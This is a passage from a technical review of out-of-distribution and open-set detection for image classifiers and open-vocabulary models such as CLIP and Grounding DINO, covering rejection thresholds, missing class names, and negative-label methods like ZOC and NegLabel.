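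How much this constrains a real system depends on d. If altered dog images and images of unknown objects differ enough, the right-hand side falls below zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reply that unknown images are so diverse that some will always resemble altered known ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that d is small for a particular list. The theorem also applies to the penalty, not the share of wrong names. With ten classes, a classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 and each of the others about 0.09 incurs a large penalty but still returns the right name.

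The experiments show a conflict on small images between recognizing noisy images of known classes and rejecting unknown images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the test images. Without special training, the classifier named 87% of the noisy images correctly, and its detector accepted 42% of unknown images. Training the classifier to be unsure about other classes cut the share of unknown images accepted to 7%, but it then named only 73% of the noisy images correctly.

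The trade-off depends on how strong the training is. With a detector based on Energy, the weakest setting lowered the share of unknown images accepted from 21% to 15% and left the error rate on noisy images at about 9.5%. Stronger settings raised that error rate to as much as 24%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, none of the five earlier methods lost more than 1.6 points of accuracy on noisy images, but none improved detection much.

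Zhang, Feng and colleagues also propose a method, DUL, that largely avoids the conflict. Its classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. For two classes, the Dirichlet parameters (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the first distribution is concentrated around that average and the second is widely spread. DUL trains the classifier to spread the distribution for images of unlisted classes while keeping the average the same. The spread can then serve as a warning without changing the classifier's answers. On CIFAR-10, DUL classified 88% of the noisy images correctly and accepted only 6% of unknown images, so the two aims are compatible at least on that dataset.

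This conflict doesn't arise in the same form for someone who types names into an unmodified CLIP model. A threshold determines whether the model returns the closest name, but it cannot change which name is closest. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, four detectors applied to the same already trained classifier all left its accuracy on noisy images at 87.35%. The user can still lose correct answers by setting the threshold too high for unusual-looking images. The conflict matters again when someone fine-tunes the model, although *ΔEnergy* (2025) reports a fine-tuning objective for vision-language models that improves both abilities.

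### Accepting only what the model gets right

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, define the pictures a system should accept as those the deployed model names correctly. The system should reject all others, whatever the reason for the error. That includes every picture of an unlisted class, because any name from the list would be wrong. A picture of a listed class should be accepted or rejected depending on whether the model names it correctly.

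This extends failure detection, the task of catching a classifier's own mistakes, which Hendrycks and Gimpel studied alongside unknown inputs in 2016. Averly and Chao argue that accepting only the images a model names correctly also resolves the dispute over sketches and night-time photos. Their rule would accept all of these images if the model named them all correctly, as full-spectrum detection requires, and reject them all if a weak model named none correctly.

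Their figures for CLIP show how much can go wrong when a system accepts every image of a listed class. They used the top softmax share as the score and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photos. Their largest CLIP model then accepted 87.4% of sketches of the same classes but named only 59.6% of the sketches correctly. Even if every correctly named sketch passed the threshold, about 28% of all the sketches must have passed with a wrong name. The system rejected only 12.6% of the sketches, correctly named or not, so with this score, accepting misnamed sketches is a bigger problem than rejecting correctly named ones.

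The same model named 87.7% of the ImageNet-R renditions correctly and accepted 96.1%, so accepting everything does much less harm there. A standard classifier trained on ImageNet photos named 24.1% of the sketches correctly and accepted 65.7%. Whether accepting sketches is reasonable therefore depends heavily on the model, as Averly and Chao contend. These models are old, and a stronger one would presumably have a smaller gap between the share of images it accepts and the share it names correctly.

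Averly and Chao compared five scores and found that the simplest, the top softmax share, was generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the newer scores tended to mix together. No score was best at detecting unlisted classes for every model. They recommend setting the threshold to accept 95% of *correctly named* photos of listed classes instead of 95% of all such photos. Misnamed photos tend to have low scores, so leaving them out raises the threshold. With a standard ImageNet classifier, this reduced the share of unknown images accepted for every score they tested.

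Averly and Chao's definition is awkward when the model is poor, because their ideal detector then rejects many images of listed classes. Noda and colleagues' wildlife test includes 3,801 photos of listed animals from familiar camera locations, and plain CLIP names about 290 of them correctly. A full-spectrum detector should accept all 3,801, while Averly and Chao's ideal detector would accept only the 290. If rejection means "none of these", it would be wrong for more than 3,500 photos. But Averly and Chao describe rejection as a sign that the user needs to step in, and on that reading rejecting those photos is sensible.

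A model can also be right by luck. If the list contains only "dog" and "goat", a model that guesses at random on hopelessly blurred photos will get about half of them right. Under the definition, a detector should accept those photos and reject the rest, although nothing in the photos distinguishes the two groups. A detector can't do this in practice, and a user wouldn't want it to. The user needs an estimate of the *chance* that the answer is right.

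### How the cost of an error sets the threshold

The chance of being right becomes a decision once the user says how bad a wrong answer is. Let p be the chance that the returned name is correct, and suppose that a wrong name costs ten times as much as a rejection, while a right name costs nothing. Taking a rejection as 1 unit,

- the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × 10, and
- the cost of rejecting is 1.

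Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 1, which means that p must be above 0.9.

Suppose the system has a 97% chance of correctly naming the clear sketch of a dog and a 60% chance of correctly naming the badly blurred photo. The expected loss from accepting is 0.3 for the sketch and 4 for the photo, so the system should accept the sketch and reject the photo. Both are still known inputs because they show dogs.

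If a wrong name is only twice as bad as a rejection, the threshold drops to 50% and the system accepts the blurred photo too. Someone sorting holiday photos might choose that threshold, while someone deciding which animals get a drug that is poisonous to goats would set it far above 90%. How bad a wrong name is affects what the system should do with a picture, but not whether the picture belongs to a listed class. This is a good reason not to define unknown inputs by what a system should reject.

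The calculation needs a real probability, and CLIP's softmax scores don't qualify because they change with the temperature. A user can estimate p by collecting labelled pictures, grouping them by score and finding the fraction of each group that the system named correctly. The estimate holds only for pictures like those in the collection. If the collection contains no sketches, the user has little reason to trust the estimate for a sketch.

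### Rejecting pictures that no longer show enough

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that some images with a changed appearance should be rejected even when the model labels them correctly. A change can hide, distort or remove the visible signs on which a decision depends. The task is then ill-posed because the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, even though the classes are the same. A doctor shouldn't rely on a label that is correct only by coincidence.

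This deals with the lucky guesses that are a problem for Averly and Chao's definition. It also separates failures that a better model might fix, such as those on a clear sketch, from failures that require the user to take another photo. If blur has removed everything that distinguishes a dog from a goat, no model can do better than guess from how common the animals are.

With a typed vocabulary, though, whether a picture shows enough depends on the names in the list. The blurred photo doesn't show enough to choose between "dog" and "goat", but it may easily show enough to choose between "animal" and "vehicle". This doesn't come up for Anthony and colleagues, who work with fixed medical and industrial classes.

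It is also hard to show that a task is ill-posed. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photos without pen marks, then tested them on photos with ink near the lesion. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 with black. They take such falls to confirm that the images lie outside the model's reliable range, which seems right. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the lesion has become unreadable, since the ink may only disrupt the classifier. Testing dermatologists on the same photos would help to show whether the lesion is still readable.

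Their main finding was that most of the 40 detection methods they tested detected marks more easily when the colour resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. Existing detectors may therefore miss some of these images. Red ink, which looks like a lesion, was easier to detect than black ink. For the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training images, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red. The effect persisted when they digitally recoloured the colour charts in some of the photos, so other differences between the photos can't fully explain it.

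How easily the Mahalanobis score detected a colour of ink correlated only weakly (0.39) with how much that colour harmed accuracy. A user can't assume that a high score means the picture is safe to classify. Anthony and colleagues left CLIP out because its training data probably include these public images, so it isn't known whether scores based on class names have the same weakness.

They also wrongly cite *OpenOOD v1.5* and Averly and Chao as treating changes of appearance as out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts the altered images as in-distribution, and Averly and Chao would reject only those the model misclassifies.

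### Giving separate warnings

The policies so far end in a single verdict, which loses information that the user may need. The chance of a right answer is a product of two chances:

chance of a right name = chance that the class is listed × chance of the right name if it is listed

Suppose a sharp photo shows an animal that may be a dog or a wolf, and only "dog" is listed. There is a 62% chance that the animal belongs to a listed class and, if it does, a 97% chance that the system names it correctly. A second, blurred photo certainly shows a listed animal, but the system has only a 60% chance of naming it correctly. The overall chance of a correct name is about 60% for each photo, so a user who requires 90% should reject both. The user may then need to add a new name to the list for the first animal and take a better photo of the second.

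Existing methods already contain some of the parts for two warnings, though their inventors use them for other ends. The method that Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed for full-spectrum detection, SEM, estimates how usual a picture is in two ways. One estimate uses features from the last layers of the network, which reflect both class and style. The other uses simple statistics from the first layer, which mostly reflect style. The score is

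SEM = log(probability of all features) − log(probability of style features)

In an invented example, an ordinary photo of a dog might have logarithms of −10 and −4, for a SEM of −6. A sketch of a dog might have −15 and −9, which also gives −6, so any SEM threshold would accept both or reject both. A photo of an unlisted animal might have −14 and −4, for a SEM of −10, and fall below the threshold. Subtracting the style term keeps the sketch from being mistaken for a new class. A system could also report the style term to tell the user that the picture probably shows a listed class but looks unusual.

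The subtraction is valid only if class and style vary independently, as Yang, Zhou and Liu assume. Class and style are often related in real photos. Polar bears, for example, mostly appear against snow and ice, so a white background is some evidence about the class. SEM also learns both probabilities from images of the listed classes, so someone with only a typed list would have to collect those images.

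DUL instead uses the spread of its Dirichlet distribution to detect a new class, and the average class probabilities to measure how sure the classifier is of its answer. These outputs are closer to a membership warning and a reliability warning, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested DUL on classifiers with fixed classes and extra training images, not on CLIP with typed class names.

A warning that the system's answer may be wrong is more useful for deciding whether to accept a picture than a warning that the picture looks unusual. The largest CLIP model in Averly and Chao's tests correctly named 87.7% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, so rejecting every picture with an unusual style would discard mostly correct answers. Knowing that the style is unusual helps more afterwards, when working out why the system is unsure. With "dog", "goat" and "yellowfin leatherjacket" on the list, the verdicts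 and remedies might be as follows.

| Picture | Belongs to a listed class? | Is the name likely to be right? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sketch of a dog | Yes | Yes | Accept the name |
| Badly blurred photo of a dog | Yes | No, the picture shows too little | Take another photo |
| Sharp photo of a yellowfin leatherjacket, a fish that the model has not learned | Yes | No, the model doesn't know the name | Supply labelled pictures or change the model |
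| Sharp photo of a wolf | No | No, the right name is missing | Add "wolf" to the list or leave the picture unnamed |

Only the wolf is an unknown input. A detector that accepted only the sketch would suit a user who wanted reliable names, but it would be wrong to reject the blurred dog and the fish if the user wanted to know what was missing from the list.

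## Whether an open-vocabulary system still has an unknown class

An open-vocabulary model has learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which show most of the things that people photograph. It can seem to follow that hardly anything is unknown to it. Miller and colleagues set out in 2024 to test this view, which rests on an argument of roughly this kind:

1. A system meets an unknown input when the input's class was absent from training.
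2. Training on the web covers almost every class.
3. So a system trained on the web meets almost no unknown inputs.

The claim about coverage is too strong, since Chen and colleagues found 674 class names that never occur in the captions of a collection of 400 million images. But the argument would fail even if the web covered everything, because it defines unknown inputs by the training data instead of the user's list. If the list is "bowl" and "cup" and the picture shows a vase, a model that recognises vases perfectly still has no correct name to return.

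A more careful defence of web-scale training is that a model trained on images of vases should give a vase low scores for "bowl" and "cup". A threshold would then reject the vase even though "vase" is not in the user's vocabulary. An experiment can test whether the scores work this well.

### Each image with and without its own name

Miller and colleagues ran six classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, first with all 1,000 class names on the list and then with each image's correct class name removed. They recorded the score of every correct answer in the first run. Every answer in the second run is an open-set error, in which the model assigns an unknown input to a listed class.

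They then set a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers and calculated precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table gives each classifier's result under the best of the scores they tried. The last column gives the precision from accepting every answer, which a score unrelated to the image would also achieve on average.

| Classifier | Accuracy with the full list | Precision at 95% recall | Precision if everything is accepted |
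|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 46.2% | 38.3% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 46.8% | 38.8% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 56.3% | 43.4% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 52.1% | 43.1% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 58.4% | 44.0% |

About half of the accepted answers were wrong, and using the scores was only 8 to 14 percentage points better than accepting everything. The threshold let through about 34,000 of the 50,000 open-set errors for CLIP and about 27,000 for LanguageBind, the best of the six. When the threshold was raised until 95% of the accepted answers were correct, no classifier kept more than 11.1% of its correct answers.

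The scores carry some information about unlisted classes, and the better ones reach an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.85, but this is not enough to prevent errors when an input's class is missing from the list.

Many users would see better figures than these, for two reasons. First, the test contains one unknown image for every known one. If unknown images were a tenth as common, the same CLIP threshold would give a precision of about 90%. That figure, like those of Miller and colleagues, leaves out images of listed classes that the model misnames. Second, the unknown images are hard. Removing the name of one dog breed, for example, leaves over a hundred others that the model could wrongly assign.

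Miller and colleagues also compared open-set errors with ordinary mistakes, where the right name is on the list but the model picks another. With a softmax score, CLIP's precision at 95% recall was 68.5% against ordinary mistakes and 46.2% against open-set errors. They conclude that the scores handle open-set errors worse. But much of that gap may come from the number of errors of each kind, because CLIP made 18,977 ordinary mistakes and, by design, 50,000 open-set errors. AUROC doesn't depend on these counts, and for five of the six classifiers it differed by less than 0.03 between the two kinds of error, so a missing name seems to be about as hard to notice as an ordinary mistake.

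Miller and colleagues tested seven object detectors on 4,952 COCO photos. For each photo, they removed the names of all its labelled classes from the vocabulary and counted the boxes that a detector still reported. Each detector produced between 112,923 and 1,485,600 such boxes in total, or roughly 20 to 300 per photo.

Those totals are a poor guide to what a user would see because Miller and colleagues applied no minimum score. Two of the detectors produced exactly 300 boxes per photo and two others exactly 100, which suggests that they filled a fixed quota. Precision is more informative because it takes the scores into account. At 95% recall, precision ranged from 5.9% to 21.9%. A stricter threshold, at which 95% of the accepted boxes were correct, kept 16% to 49% of the correct boxes, a much better result than the classifiers'. The detectors made fewer confident errors, but many of their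 correct boxes had low scores.

ViLD had an AUROC of 0.97 but a precision of only 7.5% at 95% recall. It made more than 90 open-set errors for every correct box, so even a small share of those errors outnumbered the correct boxes.

### Adding random words to the list

A model that must always choose a name can still reject images if some of the names are meaningless. Miller and colleagues added strings of two to eight random letters, such as "braxl", to the vocabulary and counted an image as rejected if its best match was one of these strings. With 2,500 strings, ImageBind's open-set errors fell from 50,000 to 22,872. Its accuracy on listed classes also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%, because about 4,200 photos that it had named correctly now matched a random string better than the correct name.

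The same strings helped CLIP much less. Its errors fell to 35,092, but its precision at 95% recall rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%. The strings mostly removed low-scoring errors that a threshold would have rejected anyway.

Adding random words helped OV-DETR more than the other detectors. With 100 of them, its errors fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118, and its average precision for listed objects fell from 43.0 to 40.1. When Miller and colleagues gave Detic 100 random embeddings instead of words, it made no open-set errors and scored 100% on every open-set measure, but it found only 371 of the 14,670 objects it had found before. The perfect scores are misleading because the measures count only the correct detections that remain after the extra entries are added, so a detector that reports almost nothing can still score 100%.

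Random letters are crude negative labels, and ones designed for the purpose can work better. But the experiment shows that a model's errors depend on which other labels are available, even when its training stays the same.

### Counted errors that may be right answers

The protocol assumes that removing an image's label leaves no correct name on the list. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this requires accurate labels, and ImageNet's labels are often inaccurate. If "laptop" is missing and the model answers "notebook", the test counts the answer as wrong, though few people would. *Are we done with ImageNet?* lists "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as another such pair, along with "missile" and "projectile, missile". Kisel and colleagues found 151 classes, in 48 groups, that overlap with another class or usually appear together with one. For example, an African elephant is also a "tusker", and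 a bathtub is also a "tub".

Many photos also contain objects from several listed classes. One ImageNet photo of a computer mouse shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a printer and a desk. If "mouse" were removed from the list, "printer" would be a correct answer, but it would be counted as an error. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show several listed classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a higher share. Its annotators relabelled 625 classes and gave about 40% of the images more than one valid label and about 5% none.

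Some labels are wrong. About 6% of the photos that ImageNet files under "weasel" show minks. If the list lacks "weasel", a model that answers "mink" for one of these photos is right, but the protocol marks it wrong. Ordinary accuracy tests have a similar problem. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a panel reviewed the answers still marked wrong for strong ImageNet models and found that some were correct. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which describes a new effort to relabel the whole validation set, finds that the set's errors carry over into test sets derived from it.

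How much this matters depends on which of Miller and colleagues' figures one uses. If a fifth of the open-set errors that passed CLIP's threshold were really correct answers, precision at 95% recall would rise from 46% to about 57%, which is still poor. The figures for very high precision are much more sensitive to such miscounting. At 95% precision, CLIP kept only 3.4% of its correct answers, or about 1,050 images, along with about 55 errors. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the laptop and notebook classes alone could account for that many errors. The 3.4% figure therefore doesn't show that CLIP is almost never confident and right.

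A fairer test would remove every name that applies to a photo, and the newer labels make this possible. The detector results are less open to this objection because Miller and colleagues already removed these names, as far as COCO's labels allow, and because COCO's 80 everyday names overlap much less than ImageNet's 1,000.

### Newer models

The six classifiers in the 2024 tests are several generations old. Miller and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers also did better when the correct name was missing from the vocabulary, so newer ones would probably improve on the results in the table above. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports an accuracy of 85.0% for SigLIP 2 on ImageNet's original labels and 92.9% on a subset with cleaner ones, compared with 78.5% for the best of the six. But even a more accurate model can't return the correct name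 if the vocabulary lacks it, and for detectors Miller and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and open-set performance.

Tests confirm that newer detectors still have this problem. In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) gave detectors one class name at a time. They used LVIS, a collection in which annotators have confirmed that certain classes are absent from each photo, so reporting one of those classes is an error even allowing for near-synonyms. At a score threshold of 0.25, one version of the detector LLMDet averaged 2.4 false reports for each pairing of a photo with an absent class. In one example, Grounding DINO, a related detector, reported a tractor in a photo of a golden retriever.

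These errors were as common for 57 everyday classes as for 1,146 rarer ones, at about 2.3 false reports per photo-name pair in both groups, so a lack of training on the classes doesn't explain them. The detector usually stopped labeling the dog a "tractor" when Ruis and colleagues added the name of something in the photo. It can evidently tell a dog from a tractor, but it has no better match when "tractor" is the only name it is given.

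How well a detector can reject absent names and still find the objects that are present depends heavily on its design. LLMDet and Grounding DINO use early fusion, mixing information from the typed names into the image features before deciding what each box contains. Late-interaction detectors keep the two separate and compare them at the end, as CLIP does. Ruis and colleagues raised each detector's threshold until it made only one false report per 20 absent names, then measured how well it still found present objects. Average precision fell from 0.466 to 0.125 for the same version of LLMDet, but only from 0.349 to 0.316 for OV-DINO, a late-interaction detector.

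In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more common situation, in which a user lists a few classes and the photo also contains others. They gave the detectors eight of COCO's 80 class names and counted takeovers, cases where a box for a listed class covers an unlisted object. A large Grounding DINO model produced 52 takeovers per 100 unlisted objects, and a large LLMDet model produced 58. In one photo, Grounding DINO labeled a vase as a bowl with a score of 0.294.

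The count includes any report that scores above 0.05. A stricter threshold would produce fewer takeovers, though the vase would still have passed at 0.25. Neither detector is weak, and both appeared well after CLIP, so the list still limits what a system can correctly report in late 2026.

### Listing every noun

If unknown inputs arise because names are missing from the vocabulary, one remedy is to add every noun in the dictionary. In theory, every picture would then have a correct name.

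Miller and colleagues kept the ImageNet images and added more and more names from WordNet to the vocabulary. Each new name shared a grandparent with an ImageNet class but not a parent, so it was related to the class but not very closely. Averaged over ten random selections, both accuracy and open-set performance got worse as the list grew, because each added wrong name could outscore the right one. Using a whole dictionary as the vocabulary would be harder still, because it also contains the close relatives and synonyms that this experiment left out.

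Ming and colleagues' results seem to support the same conclusion. They used the same CLIP model and the same four collections of unknown images with label lists of different lengths.

| List | Number of names | Unknown images accepted (average FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 0.33% |
| Twenty ImageNet classes | 20 | 2.60% |
| A hundred ImageNet classes | 100 | 32.58% |
| All ImageNet classes | 1,000 | 42.74% |
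| Foods | 101 | 1.86% |
| Bird species | 200 | 7.09% |

When the vocabulary grows from 10 to 100 ImageNet names, the share of unknown images the system accepts rises about a hundredfold. Length alone can't explain this, because with a list of 101 foods the system accepts fewer than 2% of the same images. Foods resemble one another and have little in common with the unknown images, which were photos of plants, scenes and textures. A hundred mixed ImageNet classes are far more varied, so an unlisted scene is more likely to resemble one of them. This counts against using a whole dictionary as the vocabulary, since it is the longest and most varied list possible.

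A longer list can also help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grounding DINO's average precision for the eight wanted classes rose from 55.8 to 72.0 when it processed all 80 names and a program then discarded reports of the other 72. These scores used a loose requirement on how well the boxes fit. Most of the benefit came from names of things that were in the photo.

A better version of the dictionary proposal would have the model compare a picture with every noun but return only the user's names. Zhang and colleagues built a small version, in which CLIP proposes up to eight extra names for each photo and the detector uses them but cannot report them. Takeovers fell from 52 to 11 per 100 unlisted objects for Grounding DINO and from 58 to 25 for LLMDet.

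But someone still has to supply the user's names, because a complete dictionary has a correct name for every object but doesn't specify which objects the user wants. Suppose a caterer wants a system to count the bowls and cups in a photo that also shows a vase and a tablecloth. With a complete dictionary, a perfect model could correctly label the vase "vase", but the program couldn't determine from that label whether the caterer wants vases counted. The model could also correctly label a bowl "tableware", "crockery" or "container", and the program would have to work out which of these labels means "bowl". It could also return "tablecloth", which the caterer didn't ask for.

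To answer the caterer's question, the program needs to know which names in the dictionary are wanted. Those names are the user's vocabulary again, and the vase is still an unknown input relative to that vocabulary. Only a user who wants every noun accepted has no unknown inputs, apart from things that have no name yet. For that user, errors once caused by missing names become cases where the program picks the wrong name from a huge number of candidates.

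### Four things called "unknown"

Unknown inputs therefore exist for any list that leaves something out. Whether the system has an unknown class is a separate question, and people use "unknown class" for at least four arrangements. The table shows what each would do with the vase if it works as intended and the list is "bowl" and "cup".

| Arrangement | What happens to the vase | What the user learns |
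|---|---|---|
| No unknown class | The system returns "bowl" or "cup", whichever is closer | A wrong name |
| A "background" class | The vase matches an extra entry, and the detector drops it | Nothing |
| A rejected score | Every listed name scores below the threshold | From a classifier, that no listed name fits; from a detector, nothing |
| An explicit "other" class | The detector draws a box labelled "unknown" | That something unlisted is there, and where |

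Plain CLIP classification has no unknown class. Adding a score such as maximum concept matching (MCM) and a threshold allows the classifier to reject an image instead of labeling it. Because it judges the whole image at once, the user can see when an image has been rejected.

Detectors commonly have a background class because they propose many candidate boxes and need to discard those that contain nothing of interest. In six of the seven detectors that Miller and colleagues tested, this class was an extra embedding, usually a row of zeros and in one case the word "background". A blank wall and an unlisted vase should both be assigned to it, so even when the class works perfectly, the output doesn't distinguish between them. The six detectors made their open-set errors with this class in place.

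Detectors also discard boxes with low scores. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes that developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best average precision on the known classes, so unknown objects don't affect the choice. The detector may then report an unlisted object as a listed class or ignore it. For the caterer, only the false report is an error, since an ignored vase doesn't affect the count of bowls. For a self-driving car, ignoring an unlisted object in the road could be worse than misnaming it.

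In *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) write that open-vocabulary detectors tend to misname unlisted objects that resemble a listed class and to ignore those that don't. The golden retriever reported as a tractor doesn't fit this pattern, possibly because the detectors differ. Li and colleagues build on YOLO-World, which Ruis and colleagues count as a late-interaction model, whereas the worst "tractor" errors come from early fusion.

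Current open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and LLMDet mostly rely on a rejected score. Ruis and colleagues found that the early-fusion models have no "none of the above" option at the stage where they mix names with image features. The title of the original Grounding DINO paper still calls it a method for "open-set object detection", but the phrase there means that the detector accepts any name a user types, not that it notices when a name is missing. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes a separate presence score in SAM 3, the model that outlines whatever a phrase names. A low presence score indicates that the named thing is absent, but not what is there instead.

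An explicit "other" class exists mainly in research systems for open-set and open-world detection. Most of these learn a fixed set of known classes from labelled boxes and don't accept typed names. Li and colleagues add an embedding for "unknown" to an open-vocabulary detector, which accepts typed names, but their full method also trains on labelled examples of the known classes.

Such detectors still miss many unknown objects. The best detector in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found 39.2% of the unknown objects in COCO-Open, a test whose photos have labels for both known and unknown objects. A higher figure wouldn't necessarily mean a better detector, because, as NEST's developers Zhang and colleagues point out, a detector could find almost every unknown object by covering the photo with a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown". They therefore also compared detectors limited to the same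 average number of "unknown" boxes per photo, and NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as two earlier detectors.

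## Ways of giving a system an unknown class

A caterer who lists "bowl" and "cup" can't also list everything else that might stand on a table. Researchers have built systems that can label a vase "unknown" either by giving it something else to match or by detecting that neither name fits. Each method replaces "belongs to no listed class" with something a program can compute, and the methods fail on different images.

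### Guessing the missing names

The simplest case is when the user knows what else will turn up. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photos, as the list and took unknown inputs from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They gave CLIP all 110 names and scored each picture by the total softmax probability of the listed ones. The AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.695 when CLIP had only the listed names. When the unknown inputs were photos of house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.997.

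ZOC, the method of Esmaeilpour and colleagues, guesses such names afresh for each picture:

1. A text generator, trained on captioned everyday photos, describes the picture.
2. At each position in the description, ZOC keeps the 35 likeliest words instead of only the best one.
3. CLIP compares the picture with the listed names and the guessed words together, and softmax gives each a share.
4. The total share of the guessed words is the score for "unknown".

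"Unknown" now means "better described by some other word". The guessed words don't have to include the right name. In the earlier boat example, "boat" was not among them, but other guesses fitted the picture better than "airplane" or "bird". ZOC's AUROC averaged 0.910 over five tests on small images, compared with 0.873 for CLIP's top softmax share.

The generator may suggest another word for a listed class. When "espresso" was on the list, it suggested "coffee", and one photo of an espresso got a high score for "unknown". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, point out that a caption generator will naturally produce synonyms of the right name when the picture shows a listed class. They rebuilt ZOC for the 1,000 ImageNet names with a newer image-describing model, which often wrote "dog" where the listed name was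 "Alaskan Malamute". They had ChatGPT remove words too similar to the listed names, but the rebuilt ZOC still accepted 85% of unknown images as known at the usual threshold, compared with 44% for MCM. Because a rival group rebuilt ZOC, the exact figure deserves some caution.

ZOC can also miss unknown inputs. When the list included "school bus" and "go-kart" but not "tractor", images of tractors tended to get low "unknown" scores, because a listed name described them about as well as any name ZOC generated.

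### Thousands of distant words

NegLabel, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose instead, uses the same negative labels for every picture. It takes the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, measures how far each lies from the listed names in CLIP's text embedding space, and keeps the 10,000 most distant. The score is

NegLabel = L / (L + N)

where L is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the listed names, N is the same sum over the negative labels, s is the similarity between the picture and a name, and the temperature τ is 0.01. A picture is unknown if too little of the total share goes to the list.

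In this invented example, the list is "dog" and "cat", and "tundra" is the only negative label.

| Picture | "dog" | "cat" | "tundra" | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Dog in the snow | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Wolf in the snow | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Wolf in a zoo | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

For the wolf in the snow, dividing by 0.01 puts "tundra" one unit ahead of "dog". If "dog" has a weight of 1, "cat" has a weight of 0.007 and "tundra" has a weight of 2.72, so the score is 1.007/3.725, or 0.27. A threshold of 0.9 would correctly reject this wolf, but it would also reject the dog in the snow and accept the wolf in the zoo.

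The ideal negative label for both wolves would be "wolf". But NegLabel chooses words that are far in meaning from the listed labels, so it is likely to leave out "wolf", which is close to "dog". It detects whether a picture is closer to these distant words than to the listed labels, so a wolf is accepted as a dog unless something about the picture suggests a distant word.

The full method reduces the effect of any one word by dividing the 10,000 labels into 100 groups, computing a score within each group and averaging the results. An accidental match with "tundra" then lowers only one of the dog's hundred scores. But a wolf that matched "tundra" and no other negative label would also average about 0.99 and be accepted as known. The method therefore depends on unknown pictures loosely matching many negative labels. Jiang and colleagues' examples fit this, since the best-matching negative labels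 for unknown photos are sometimes plainly wrong but still reduce the list's share.

They use a simplified model to explain why more negative labels help. Suppose each negative label matches a picture of a known class with probability 0.01 and a picture of an unknown class with probability 0.02. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, so a known picture can easily get more matches than an unknown one by chance. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two ranges hardly overlap. The model assumes that all labels have the same probability of matching and that they match independently. Near-synonyms such as "tundra" and "snowfield" would violate the independence assumption.

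The experiments only partly agree with the model. On the ImageNet list, the system accepted 36% of unknown images with 1,000 negative labels, 25% with 10,000, and 32% with 50,000. The rate rose again because each added word is closer to the list than the ones before. The 100 most distant words were almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.532, while 100 words chosen at random reached 0.903. Jiang and colleagues explain that the most distant words are far from both known and unknown pictures. A good negative label has to be far from the list but still close to things people photograph.

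NegLabel averages 25%, compared with 44% for MCM and 15% when Jiang and colleagues supplied the true names of the unknown classes, as Fort and colleagues had done. Distant words therefore give more than half the improvement that the true names give. NegLabel's results range from 2% for photos of plants, which have little in common with ImageNet's animals and objects, to 44% for textures.

Adding up the shares of all the listed names helps when a known input's score is split among several of them. For an ImageNet photo of a husky in a shark costume, CLIP gave the largest share to "great white shark" and some to two breeds of sled dog. MCM treats such a split as a sign of an unknown input. NegLabel accepts the photo because all three names are on the list. This is correct under the definition, even though the returned name is wrong.

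Its weakness is unlisted classes that closely resemble listed ones. In Noda and colleagues' test on sibling classes, NegLabel did slightly worse than MCM.

### Negative labels that describe listed things

Distance in embedding space is also a poor guide to what a name covers. NegLabel measures a word's distance from the listed name at the fifth percentile, rather than from the closest one, so that a few odd names on the list don't distort the selection. On a list of 100 household things that includes "dog", that is about the fifth-closest name. "Husky" is very close to "dog", but its fifth-closest name might be "slipper", so "husky" could count as distant and be selected as a negative label. A photo of a husky would then match "husky" better than "dog", and the system would reject a dog as unknown.

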